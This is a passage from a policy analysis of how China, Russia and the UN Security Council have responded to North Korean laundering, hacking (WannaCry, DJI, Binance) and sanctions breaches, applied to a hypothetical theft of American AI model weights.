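Some launderers serve both North Korea and the gangs that defraud Chinese citizens. The clearest example is Huione, a Cambodian group of financial companies. In October 2025, FinCEN cut it off from the American financial system, calling it a critical node for laundering the proceeds of North Korean thefts and of investment scams. In these scams, a fraudster befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

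North Korea was one of Huione's smaller known sources of money. When the Treasury proposed the measure in May 2025, it estimated that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts, or just under 1%. Huione also ran a Chinese-language marketplace on the messaging service Telegram, where launderers advertised to anyone with dirty money. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels in May 2025, and many of the sellers moved to competitors.

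This overlap could help the United States. If Chinese police pursued Huione's customers for defrauding Chinese people, they would also disrupt a route for North Korea's money, without having to accuse North Korea or admit that the United States had asked. They could pursue anyone who helped hide a stolen model in the same way, if that person also worked for the scammers.

### China's answer to its critics

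The Chinese government says that it enforces sanctions, but only those of the UN. Xinhua's *China opposes to U.S. charges against Chinese companies* (2016) reports that the day after the United States announced the Hongxiang charges, the foreign ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang objected to "long arm jurisdiction", which means applying one country's laws to people and companies elsewhere. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington said that China had implemented the UN resolutions "earnestly and faithfully".

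The government repeated the objection as American sanctions increased. In November 2017 the United States sanctioned 13 Chinese and North Korean organisations, which the foreign ministry called wrong, according to the South China Morning Post's *China takes aim at US sanctions on Chinese and North Korean companies* (2017). When the United States announced its largest package of North Korea sanctions in February 2018, China lodged "stern representations" and warned that such measures could harm cooperation between the two countries, according to CGTN's *China demands US stop unilateral sanctions on DPRK*. In another reply, reported by NK News, the ministry said China would deal with sanctions breaches under its own laws and without American help.

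Some evidence supports part of China's case. Open Nuclear Network found that in 2016 and 2017 China's foreign ministry usually sent new UN resolutions to other ministries and provincial governments within two working days. Trade bans followed in days or weeks. In the three years for which the UN panel published figures, China answered 15 of the panel's 19 requests for information or visits, while the United States answered two of seven and all countries together answered about a third. These figures suggest that China did not simply ignore the panel, though an answer may not lead to an arrest.

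China was slower when the rules covered technology. It took two to eight months to publish lists of banned goods with both civilian and military uses, probably because several agencies had to agree on them. A ban on giving model weights to North Korea might take at least as long, since officials would first have to agree on which models to cover.

The Hongxiang case also gives China a reasonable legal argument. Prosecutors accused Ma of hiding KKBC's payments between 2009 and 2015, but the UN did not put KKBC on its sanctions list until March 2016. China could therefore say she had broken American rules that did not apply to her. This argument is limited because the UN had already sanctioned the arms dealer and the two companies that KKBC served, and its rules also covered those acting on their behalf.

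The argument does not apply to the aluminium oxide, because China's own commerce ministry had banned its sale to North Korea in 2013, two years before Hongxiang's shipments. China also would not need American sanctions to punish a broker who knowingly hid stolen cryptocurrency, since hiding the proceeds of crime is an offence under Chinese law.

### How China treats scam bosses

China has been much more forceful towards criminals who target its own citizens. In Kokang, a part of Myanmar on the Chinese border, powerful families and their militias protected compounds where workers defrauded people by phone and online. Many of the victims and many of the workers were Chinese, and the gangs beat or killed some of the workers.

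One gang leader, Xu, used his local influence to help set up several compounds. His gang made more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $158 million) illegally, according to China Daily. China issued a public warrant for Xu in December 2023, and the next month Myanmar police captured him and handed him over (Cao 2026, *5 Myanmar gang members sentenced*). In September 2025 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced 11 members of another family's syndicate to death, and China executed them a few months later. A court in Guangdong province sentenced five members of a third group to death.

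China got Xu out of a neighbouring country in about a month, but 15 months after it announced the Hongxiang investigation, nobody outside the government could say what had happened to Ma, who lived in China. The crimes were very different, since the syndicates killed people, while the goods in the American complaint included sugar. But Tian and Li allegedly laundered more than $100 million, not much less than the Xu gang's gains, and the Chinese government apparently said nothing about arresting them.

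Much of the difference is probably due to who the victims were. Chinese families complained to the police about money and relatives they had lost to the scammers, and the government could win public approval by punishing the people responsible. The exchanges that North Korea robs are mostly foreign companies in a business China has banned. The Chinese public would have even less sympathy for an AI laboratory in California.

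Punishing the scam bosses was also easier diplomatically. They led local militias, and Myanmar's military government needed China's support. A trial of North Korea's launderers, by contrast, would produce embarrassing evidence about a government that China wants to keep on good terms with. China could avoid some of the embarrassment by holding the trial in secret or leaving North Korea out of the charges.

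### Ignorance, corruption or lack of will

Chinese officials may not have known everything about Hongxiang's front companies abroad, but they could hardly have missed a company that handled a fifth of the country's trade with North Korea. It is more plausible that they didn't know about the brokers before the United States named them, because stolen coins pass through thousands of wallets and a trader who cashes them may look like any other. But once the Treasury had published the names of Tian, Li and Wu, Chinese police knew whom to question. They also know how to investigate cryptocurrency. In 2020 a Chinese court confirmed the confiscation of coins worth about $4 billion from PlusToken, a scheme that had defrauded large numbers of Chinese investors.

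Corruption clearly helped Hongxiang. Ma had bought her seat in the provincial congress, and the local government in Dandong supported her. Ken Gause, a North Korea specialist at the US research organisation CNA, told Myers that people doing business on the border had many connections to "their patrons back in Beijing". But corruption did not stop China from cutting imports from North Korea by almost 90% in 2018, even though many border traders had more to lose from that than from Ma's arrest. Corruption is also a less obvious explanation for the brokers, who can work from anywhere and do not need help from customs officers.

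Lack of will therefore seems the best explanation, although the Chinese government's willingness clearly varies. It investigated Hongxiang once the United States was about to expose the company, and it cut trade when North Korea's missile and nuclear tests had become a serious problem. It has been less willing to hold a public trial that would embarrass North Korea or make China seem to take orders from Washington. Myers similarly concluded that China was wary of appearing to punish its own citizens on American orders.

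The brokers might still be the easiest of North Korea's helpers for China to punish, because they also help wealthy Chinese people move money abroad in breach of China's currency rules. If the United States named a broker to Chinese police who was selling a stolen model or paying for the servers that ran it, the police might be able to charge the broker with illegal currency trading. That would give them a reason to search the broker's computers without having to mention North Korea.

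## Does being a victim change the response? WannaCry and the answers to Western accusations

China pursued the scam bosses because they had robbed and killed Chinese people. North Korea's hackers have harmed China too. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted Chinese universities and petrol stations, as well as Russian railways, banks and police computers. When the United States later blamed North Korea, neither China nor Russia publicly agreed, and both had already pointed to the American origins of the code. But Chinese police seem to have arrested a North Korean for stealing Chinese drone secrets, so China's response may depend more on the kind of harm than on the amount.

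### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry was ransomware, but it was also a worm, so it could copy itself between computers without anyone opening an attachment. An infected machine scanned other computers on its network, and then random internet addresses, for a flaw in Windows file sharing. When the worm found a computer with the flaw, it installed itself there and repeated the search.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had found the flaw and written a program to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the program and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many people had not installed it.

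The worm appeared on Friday 12 May. Later that day a British security researcher noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing any damage. He registered the address, and copies that could reach it stopped working. Even so, WannaCry infected about 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017).

### The damage in China and Russia

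The most widely quoted Chinese figure came from Qihoo 360, an antivirus company. Bangkok Post's *29,000 Chinese institutions hit by 'ransomware'*, citing Xinhua, gives it as 29,372 institutions, including 4,341 educational ones. But Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017) reports attacks on nearly 30,000 internet addresses, with over 10,000 schools, hospitals and government agencies affected. One university may have hundreds of addresses, so a count of addresses can be much higher than a count of institutions.

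China's official count for universities was far lower. The China Education and Research Network, which operates under the education ministry, said the worm had affected 66 of the country's 1,600 universities, and complained that inaccurate reports had caused panic (*China denies universities hit hard by ransomware* (2017)). The two counts would be compatible if Qihoo 360 was counting addresses. Its 4,341 addresses would then average about 66 per affected university, or fewer, since some must have belonged to schools.

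The most visible disruption was at petrol stations. Soo, Ng and Chen report in *Tens of thousands of Chinese firms, institutes affected in WannaCry global cyberattack* that the state oil company CNPC disconnected more than 20,000 of them from its network on the Friday evening, presumably to stop the worm from spreading. Drivers had to pay in cash. By midday on Sunday, about 4,000 stations, roughly a fifth, still had problems.

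A spokeswoman for Russia's interior ministry said the worm had infected about 1,000 of the ministry's computers, less than 1% of the total (*Russia's interior ministry says computers hit by 'virus attack'* (2017)). The mobile operator MegaFon and the state railways also reported infections, and the central bank said the worm had got into a few banks. Daily Sabah (2017) cites an early estimate by security researchers that a fifth of the infected computers were in Russia, which would be about 60,000.

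President Vladimir Putin said Russian institutions had suffered no significant damage from WannaCry. Nikolai Murashov, a Russian cyber security official, later acknowledged that WannaCry and two other outbreaks in 2017 had affected some Russian critical infrastructure, according to Interfax's *WannaCry, NotPetya, Badrabbit ransomware hit about 100 countries in 2017*. He did not separate the three in that remark, so it is unclear how much WannaCry contributed.

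The Chinese and Russian governments both had reasons to play down the damage from WannaCry. Many Chinese computers ran pirated copies of Windows, a source of friction in trade talks with the United States, and the infected terminals in Russian post offices used a version that Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier. Still, the harm was probably modest. Most of it lasted days, and no Chinese family lost a relative to it, whereas some lost relatives to the scam compounds.

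### Whom the two governments blamed

Within three days, security researchers had noticed similarities between WannaCry and earlier North Korean malware, though the evidence was inconclusive. An editorial in the state-run China Daily said there were no clues to the culprit and focused on the leaked NSA code. It also accused the United States of hypocrisy over cyber espionage and its restrictions on China's Huawei, according to The China Project's *China points finger at America, not North Korea, for cyber attacks* (2017).

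At a summit in Beijing on China's Belt and Road programme on 15 May, Putin told reporters that American intelligence services were the initial source of the worm (DW's *Putin* (2017)). He compared such tools to genies that can harm their creators once let out of the lamp (NDTV (2017)). He also said that the United States had turned down a cyber security agreement Russia had offered the year before.

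Blaming North Korea would have embarrassed China. According to The China Project's summary, the New York Times pointed to the two countries' alliance and to North Korea's reliance on China Unicom. North Korea had also launched a missile on 14 May, hours before China welcomed a North Korean delegation to the Belt and Road summit. A cyberattack by the same ally that weekend would have humiliated China a second time.

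The United States accused North Korea on 18 December, 220 days after the attack. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that North Korea was "directly responsible", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Britain agreed the next day, and Bossert said other governments and companies, including Microsoft, had confirmed the finding (DW's *US and UK blame North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack* (2017)). North Korea denied it. China and Russia do not seem to have endorsed the finding.

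In 2017 and early 2018, China enforced sanctions that the Security Council had adopted over North Korea's missile and nuclear tests, not WannaCry. China suspended coal imports three months before the worm appeared.

The measures that clearly followed WannaCry were defensive. China's internet regulator told people to update their software, and its banking regulator promised better protection for banks. In its editorial, China Daily urged the country to develop its own core technologies faster. These were sensible reactions that did not require the government to confront anyone.

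China had a chance to investigate in September 2018, when American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry and the attack on Sony. Park had worked in Dalian, so Chinese police could have looked for his former colleagues and their bank records, but nothing public suggests that they did.

### An American tool in North Korean hands

China treated WannaCry as mainly an American failure, and that argument has some merit. The worm would not have spread nearly as far without the NSA's program, and the agency had known about the flaw but did not tell Microsoft until the secret was about to get out. Fortune (2017) notes that some Western commentators also considered the NSA the main culprit.

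But whoever released the worm chose to use the program, and China could have criticised both countries. In May it could fairly say that nobody had proved who was responsible. That became harder to say after the charges against Park, because the 179-page complaint traced the email accounts, internet addresses and code that connected the attacks.

A better excuse is that North Korea probably did not mean to harm China in particular. The worm had no way to avoid infecting Chinese computers, and it may have escaped before it was ready. Its payment system was so crude that the hackers could hardly tell which victims had paid, and they collected only about $140,000. A government might forgive an ally's accident more readily than a deliberate attack. But an ally that loses control of its malware is dangerous even when it means no harm, and the same would be true of an ally with a stolen AI model.

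Accepting American evidence against North Korea would also have made it harder for Russia or China to dismiss similar evidence against itself. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, one of the other outbreaks Murashov mentioned. Western governments had for years accused Chinese hackers of stealing trade secrets.

### Spying on friends

North Korea also attacks Chinese companies deliberately. MSMT reports that TraderTraitor broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI in December 2024 to get information about its research. A 2024 American indictment lists a Chinese energy company among the victims of Rim Jong Hyok, an officer of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Rim and his colleagues had extorted money from American hospitals and spent some of it on servers, which they used to steal data from the energy company, NASA and several defence firms.

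The best-known Russian victim is NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile manufacturer near Moscow. Reuters and the security company SentinelOne reported in August 2023 that North Korean hackers had been inside its network for at least five months, until May 2022. SentinelOne found out because one of the manufacturer's IT staff accidentally leaked internal messages while investigating the break-in. The hackers could read the manufacturer's email, but it is not clear whether they took any missile designs.

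The manufacturer's staff had therefore noticed the intrusion more than a year before Russia's defence minister visited Pyongyang in July 2023. Russian security officials presumably knew about it too. If so, they decided to tolerate spying by a friendly state when Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine.

China reacted more firmly to the theft of drone secrets in Shenyang, which led to the 2025 arrest that MSMT mentions. Linggong Kong, a political scientist writing in Asia Times, says the suspect was an IT specialist who was part of a wider network in China and apparently linked to North Korea's main missile development agency. North Korea reportedly recalled some of its IT staff from China afterwards. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes the arrest as a sign that North Korean IT workers are moving into defence technology.

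The Chinese government never announced the arrest. South Korea's Yonhap News Agency reported it, and several Chinese websites repeated the story, though some then deleted it. When Yonhap asked the foreign ministry, a spokesperson did not deny the details and said the two countries were "friendly neighbors" with normal exchanges of people.

This is the clearest evidence that being a victim can change China's response. But the case differed from WannaCry in other ways. The suspect was in a Chinese city, and the police did not need American evidence or a public accusation. They could also stop the theft by arresting one person, which would not have stopped a worm.

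Relations between the two countries may also have mattered. Kong thinks the arrest reflects Chinese frustration with North Korea, especially over its growing closeness to Russia. He compares it to the arrest of a North Korean in Dandong in June 2016, which reportedly came after North Korea told China it would keep its nuclear weapons programme permanently. If he is right, Chinese police may know about many thieves and arrest one when China's leaders are frustrated with North Korea.

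Two arrests in nine years are weak evidence of a pattern, and the dates are uncertain. Kong places the Shenyang arrest in late April, just after North Korea confirmed that it had sent troops to fight for Russia. MSMT places it in March, before the confirmation. If MSMT is right, the police can't have been reacting to the confirmation, though someone may have chosen to release news of the arrest just after it.

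The arrest came a few months after the DJI intrusion, and both involved drones. Nobody has publicly connected them, but the theft of drone research from a major Chinese manufacturer would have given the police a good reason to look more closely at North Korean programmers.

### Four accusations compared

The table compares official reactions to four American accusations against North Korea. "None apparent" means there seems to be no public official reply.

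| Attack | Time until the US blamed North Korea | North Korea | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sony, 2014** | 25 days | Denied it and proposed a joint investigation | Opposed cyberattacks in general and asked for facts | Called the accusation unproven | Imposed sanctions two weeks later |
| **WannaCry, 2017** | 220 days | Denied it | None apparent | None apparent | Brought charges and sanctions about nine months later |
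| **Bybit, 2025** | 5 days | Later called it a false accusation | None apparent | None apparent | Asked exchanges to block the stolen coins |
| **Binance, 2026** | 2 days | Denied it | Said it was not aware of the situation | None apparent | Trump expressed doubt and suggested talks |

China said the most after the Sony attack. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the US secretary of state by phone that China opposed all cyberattacks, including those launched through facilities in another country, but he did not name North Korea. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said nobody should draw conclusions before establishing the facts. The Obama administration was asking for China's help with North Korea's network connections at the time, which may be why China offered a statement of principle.

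Russia was less tactful, with its foreign ministry saying that the United States had offered no proof and that North Korea's anger was understandable. Sony had made a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un, so Russia could present the attack as a quarrel over an offensive film. A similar excuse for stealing an AI model would be harder to find.

North Korea's denials have hardly changed. In December 2017 it called the WannaCry accusation a "grave political provocation", almost the same words that Kim Yo Jong used about Binance nine years later. Its foreign ministry also said it felt no need to answer such allegations case by case, according to The Washington Times (2017). In May 2026 it rejected American claims about its hacking as "absurd slander" (Sobhan, 2026, *North Korea rejects US cybercrime claims as 'absurd slander'*). If model weights were stolen, a North Korean denial would therefore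 not help determine whether North Korea had taken them.

Kim Yo Jong did more than deny the Binance theft. In her statement, which ifeng published in full, she recalled that the US government had announced it would keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a strategic reserve. She suggested that people ask whose pocket the Binance money would end up in, and said the answer might be a clue to who was behind the theft.

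Kommersant's *Власти КНДР назвали провокацией обвинения в причастности к взлому Binance* (2026) reported this insinuation and the FBI's accusation to Russian readers, but neither Xinhua's Chinese report nor its English one mentioned the reserve. Xinhua may have been shortening a long statement. With Xi due to host Trump in Shenzhen two weeks later, it may also have preferred not to spread an accusation that the US government had robbed Binance.

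Mao Ning also chose to keep her reply brief. At the same press conference, she answered a question about a North Korean missile test by urging all sides to address the roots of the peninsula's problems and seek a political solution, according to The Paper. That is China's standard position on missiles. China appears to have no similar position on North Korean hacking, so Mao avoided having to invent one by saying she was not aware of the situation.

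Neither China nor Russia seems to have said anything more about Binance since then. RIA Novosti's *Пхеньян ответил на слова США о связях взломавших Binance хакеров с КНДР* (2026) reported Kim Yo Jong's denial, but the Kremlin and the Russian foreign ministry do not appear to have commented. South Korea's foreign ministry called North Korea's hacking a growing threat and said it was working closely with the United States.

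The American president did little to press them. When asked at a Halloween party about the theft, Trump said he was not concerned and added, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026). The FBI had already blamed North Korea. The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump was open to meeting Kim Jong Un. China could hardly be expected to accept the FBI's finding before Trump did. If North Korea stole a laboratory's model weights while Trump was hoping for a summit with Kim, he might again be slow to blame it.

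### Silence and private action

China is willing to name foreign hackers. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of cyberattacks on China. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that Chinese organisations had begun making such accusations in the previous two years. China's silence about WannaCry in 2017 may therefore have been partly habit. Its silence about DJI is more likely to be a favour to North Korea, or a way to protect DJI's reputation.

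Public silence is still poor evidence of private inaction, because China would probably keep quiet either way. Suppose someone thought China was equally likely to have acted privately after WannaCry or to have done nothing, and that private action would have stayed secret nine times out of ten. Hearing nothing should then lower their estimate of the chance that China acted from 50% to only about 47%. The Shenyang arrest would also have stayed secret if Yonhap had not heard about it.

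North Korea's later behavior is more informative. If Chinese officials privately warned North Korea after WannaCry, the warning did not stop its hackers from breaking into one of China's most important technology companies seven years later, or stop it from keeping IT teams in Shenyang and Dandong. Either China did not press very hard, or North Korea did not expect more hacking to have serious consequences.

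North Korea may have listened to China on some points. No later North Korean malware is known to have disrupted China as much as WannaCry did, and North Korean hackers have since concentrated on cryptocurrency companies, most of them outside mainland China. But the hackers had good reasons to change even without Chinese pressure, since WannaCry earned them little and a single cryptocurrency exchange can hold billions of dollars.

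### If the victim were an American laboratory

A theft of model weights would give China less reason to see itself as a victim than WannaCry did. The worm infected Chinese computers within hours, whereas a theft from an American laboratory would not itself disrupt anything in China. Chinese leaders would have to act on the risk that North Korea would later use or sell the model in a way that hurt them.

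China might not recognise that a stolen model had caused the harm. Every copy of WannaCry contained much the same code, so investigators could connect an infected petrol station in China with a hospital in Britain. Hackers with a stolen model could have it write different malware for each victim, and a Chinese bank might never learn that an AI model had found the flaw the hackers used.

Putin's complaint about genies would closely fit a stolen model, since an American organisation would again have built something dangerous and failed to guard it. China's grievance might be greater this time, because Chinese organisations have had no access to Mythos, whereas Microsoft had offered its patch to customers in every country before WannaCry appeared. Chinese officials could ask why they should help recover a model that Americans had refused to share even for defence.

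The United States could partly answer this by warning Chinese companies about the flaws the stolen model was likely to find. That would appeal to the interest in self-protection that China showed in 2017. But American officials would be reluctant, because Chinese intelligence agencies could use the same flaws against foreign computers before their owners fixed them.

In one respect, a theft would be easier for China to act on than WannaCry. By the time the United States blamed North Korea for the worm, the damage was seven months old and the only thing left for China to do was agree with the accusation. After a theft, American officials could privately ask for something specific, such as a search of one address. The Shenyang arrest suggests that China is more comfortable with that kind of action.

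The DJI intrusion might also help. If TraderTraitor stole the weights, the United States could give Chinese police whatever it knew about the group's attack on DJI. The police could then open a case about the theft of Chinese secrets without mentioning the American laboratory. They would still need a suspect they could arrest, and might find only the people who rented servers or moved money for the hackers.

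## What did the Security Council's consensus show? From the 2017 sanctions to the 2022 veto

In 2017, while China was avoiding the question of who had released WannaCry, it voted to punish North Korea for its missile and nuclear tests. The UN Security Council, including China and Russia, unanimously adopted three sets of sanctions, in August, September and December. This is the best example of the great powers acting together against North Korea. But in 2022 China and Russia vetoed the next set, and in 2024 Russia ended the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The consensus seems to have depended on a fear of war, which faded after 2017, and on hope for negotiations, which later failed. The theft of an AI model would probably not revive that fear or that hope.

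### Three resolutions in five months

Any of the Council's five permanent members, including China, Russia and the United States, can veto a resolution. The table lists the main measures that all 15 Council members accepted in 2017.

| | Resolution 2371 | Resolution 2375 | Resolution 2397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 5 August | 11 September | 22 December |
| **What North Korea had done** | Launched two intercontinental missiles in July | Carried out its sixth nuclear test | Launched another intercontinental missile on 28 November |
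| **Exports banned** | Coal, iron, lead, seafood | Textiles | Food, machinery, electrical equipment, wood, ships |
| **Limits on fuel it could buy** | None | Refined oil: 2 million barrels a year. Crude oil: no more than the year before | Refined oil: 500,000 barrels a year. Crude oil: 4 million |
| **Workers abroad** | No additional workers | No new work permits | All to go home within 24 months |

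The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, said at the September meeting that the bans now covered 90% of North Korea's exports (UN, 2017). Much of the cost fell on Chinese companies. BNN Bloomberg (2017) reports that North Korea exported $752 million of textiles in 2016, nearly 80% of them to China. By voting for the textile ban, China gave up about $600 million in annual trade.

China and Russia also weakened the drafts. The first American draft of the September resolution would have stopped all oil sales to North Korea and frozen Kim Jong Un's assets. According to BNN Bloomberg, the United States weakened it to win Chinese and Russian support. The law firm Steptoe noted that the final text stopped short of steps likely to cause a crisis on the peninsula in the near term.

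The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) cut the limit on refined oil by three-quarters but capped crude at roughly what analysts believed China already supplied. China had therefore agreed to take away most of North Korea's income, but not the crude oil the country needed to keep running. Russia kept an exemption for its own coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin.

The Star (2017), carrying a Reuters report, describes a last-minute change that gave countries 24 months instead of 12 to send North Korean workers home. A 12-month deadline would have passed more than a year before North Korea closed its borders in the pandemic, so China could not have used the closure to explain why so many workers were still in China.

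### What moved China and Russia

Each resolution followed a test that nobody could deny. Seismographs around the world detect nuclear explosions, and North Korea announced its tests itself. This let the Council act quickly. It adopted the August resolution eight days after the second missile launch. A theft of model weights would be much harder to prove. North Korea would deny it, and the laboratory might want to keep it secret, so governments would have to argue about what had happened before they could discuss a response.

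Fear of war was probably at least as important as the tests. Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in August. In September Haley told the Council "we will act to stop it ourselves" if North Korea did not end its weapons programmes. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, replied that he hoped the United States would not try to change the North Korean government, bring about its collapse, hurry the two Koreas into reunification, or send troops north of the 38th parallel. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the resolution's sponsors had been reluctant to reaffirm these "four nos".

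Both ambassadors also promoted a plan their governments had announced in July, under which North Korea would suspend its tests while the United States and South Korea suspended large military exercises. China evidently preferred sanctions to an American attack and saw them as a possible route to talks. An American president would be unlikely to threaten war over a stolen model, so China would have less reason to help.

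The threat to Chinese banks probably explains less about the votes. The US Treasury proposed cutting off the small Bank of Dandong in June, before the first vote. But Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin did not threaten to shut China out of the dollar system until 12 September, the day after the second vote. Nine days later Trump signed an order letting the Treasury penalise foreign banks for handling North Korean trade. Both came too late to influence the first two votes, though they may have affected the third. They probably did more to make China enforce the sanctions. After a theft of weights, the United States could threaten Chinese data centre companies in a similar way.

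### The 2022 veto

North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles in 2018, while Kim was meeting Trump. Their talks failed in 2019 without any relief from sanctions. That December China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have eased the sanctions, and they proposed another in October 2021. In early 2022 North Korea began launching intercontinental missiles again.

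In Resolution 2397, the Council had promised to restrict North Korea's fuel further if it launched another intercontinental ballistic missile. The United States proposed a resolution that would have cut the oil limits by 25%, down from 50% in a first draft. On 26 May 2022, 13 members voted for it, and China and Russia vetoed it. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) calls this the first split in the Council since it began punishing North Korea in 2006.

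The UN (2022) meeting record sets out each side's reasons. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that relying on sanctions would not work and blamed the tension on "flip-flop" American policies. He said North Korea had taken steps to reduce tension in 2018 and the United States had not responded in kind. He also criticised American strategy in the Indo-Pacific and American cooperation with Australia and Britain on nuclear submarines. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, called tighter sanctions inhumane and said that restrictions since 2006 had not made the region secure. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that two members had chosen to shield a country that was spreading weapons.

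China and Russia had both voted for the promise in Resolution 2397, but acting on it required a second vote, and by then they had changed their minds. An AI agreement that only committed governments to decide on a response after a theft would have the same weakness. It would be better to agree on duties that applied immediately, such as making a data centre preserve its records. Either government could still ignore these duties, but it could not stop them from taking effect.

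The 2022 draft is also the closest the Council has come to dealing with North Korean hacking. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, explains in *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022) that the draft would have put Lazarus on the UN sanctions list. The draft also called on countries to stop North Koreans from hacking from their territory, for instance by sending them home and closing their businesses.

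These clauses were weaker than they sound. In UN resolutions, "decides" creates an obligation, while "calls upon" usually makes a request. The draft used "decides" to forbid North Korea from breaking into the UN's own computers, but elsewhere it only asked North Korea to follow voluntary rules. Even if it had passed, it would not have specifically forbidden stealing a model from an American laboratory.

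The clauses on hacking had strong support, and China and Russia do not seem to have objected to them specifically. According to Security Council Report, the two countries opposed any new sanctions and did not engage with the American draft. Their veto is therefore weak evidence that China would reject a narrower agreement on hackers.

### How Russia ended the Panel of Experts

The Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009 and renewed its mandate unanimously for 14 years. The Panel's eight members included a Chinese and a Russian expert, so critics could not easily dismiss its findings as American propaganda.

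Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the difficult negotiations over the 2024 renewal. Russia proposed that all the sanctions expire every year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let any permanent member end them with a veto. China wanted the Panel to report less often, and only after the Council's sanctions committee had endorsed each report. That committee works by consensus, so China or Russia could have blocked any report. If the United States and China set up a joint body to investigate AI incidents, China might ask for similar control over what that body published.

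The United States made some concessions, including keeping the Panel's midterm report confidential, but Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted in favour. In the UN (2024) meeting record, Russia's representative accuses the Panel of bias and of relying on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs, and calls the sanctions "detached from reality". China's representative says sanctions should not be "set in stone or be indefinite".

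The American representative explained the veto more simply, saying that the Panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. Russia was breaching UN sanctions by getting weapons from North Korea for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative said the veto was almost like "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The timing supports this explanation. Russia had called the sanctions inhumane in May 2022 but still voted to renew the Panel in March 2023, before it was known to be receiving large quantities of North Korean ammunition.

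The mandate ended on 30 April after further talks failed. NK News reports that the talks included a Russian proposal to extend the mandate on Russia's terms. The sanctions themselves remain in force (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*), and the sanctions committee still exists. *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) reproduces a UN notice that the committee amended one entry on 13 November 2026. China and Russia must have accepted the change, though updating an entry is much easier than adding a new one.

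### Monitoring without China and Russia

Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the creation of the MSMT to October 2024. The team's eleven member countries can publish without Russia's permission. But several Council members think it lacks the legitimacy of a UN panel, and Security Council Report suggests it could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining its methods. Before publishing its 2026 report on labourers, the MSMT notified 35 countries and offered to include any substantial new information they sent.

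In its October 2025 report on cyber activity, MSMT estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. MSMT also found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work.

Neither China nor Russia seems to have published a detailed reply to these findings. In the Council, they still argue that sanctions should be eased and that the United States has done too little to encourage talks. When the eleven countries and the European Union issued a joint statement in October 2026 supporting enforcement, North Korea called it a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

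The loss of UN monitoring may have encouraged people to break the sanctions. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a Seoul human rights group's report alleging that coal exports have recovered through a shipping network in China and Russia. But China had already relaxed its enforcement in 2018, six years before the Panel ended, so the loss of monitoring can't be the only cause.

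### What the old resolutions could do about a stolen model

MSMT lists the clauses in UN resolutions that it believes apply to North Korea's hackers and IT workers, though none of the clauses mentions hacking. The Council has ordered every country to freeze the assets of the Reconnaissance General Bureau and anyone acting for it. MSMT argues that most of the hackers work for the bureau, so countries must freeze the cryptocurrency the hackers steal.

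The same argument might apply to stolen weights. The order to freeze assets covers "economic resources" as well as money, and a model that hackers could sell or use to rob exchanges is arguably an economic resource. If the bureau kept a copy in a Chinese data centre, China might already have a duty to freeze it. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Chinese lawyers could reply that the Council had bank accounts and property in mind.

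The rules on equipment are clearer. Resolution 2397 bans countries from selling or transferring to North Korea any goods under customs codes 84 and 85, which include computers, chips and memory cards. A smuggler who carried stolen weights on a memory card over the bridge from Dandong would break UN sanctions because the card itself is banned. Sending the same file over the internet would not break that rule, because customs codes apply to physical goods.

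China voted for all of these resolutions and says it enforces UN sanctions, so American officials could cite the resolutions, rather than American law, when asking it to seize a server or freeze an account. They would still have to persuade China that the server or account belonged to North Korea.

### Two accounts of the May 2026 summit

China and the United States no longer describe even their basic aim for North Korea the same way. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said they had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". Davenport (2026), in *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, reports that a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun the next day whether this was accurate. Guo said only that China's policy on the peninsula was consistent and that China wanted the parties to address the root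 causes of the problem.

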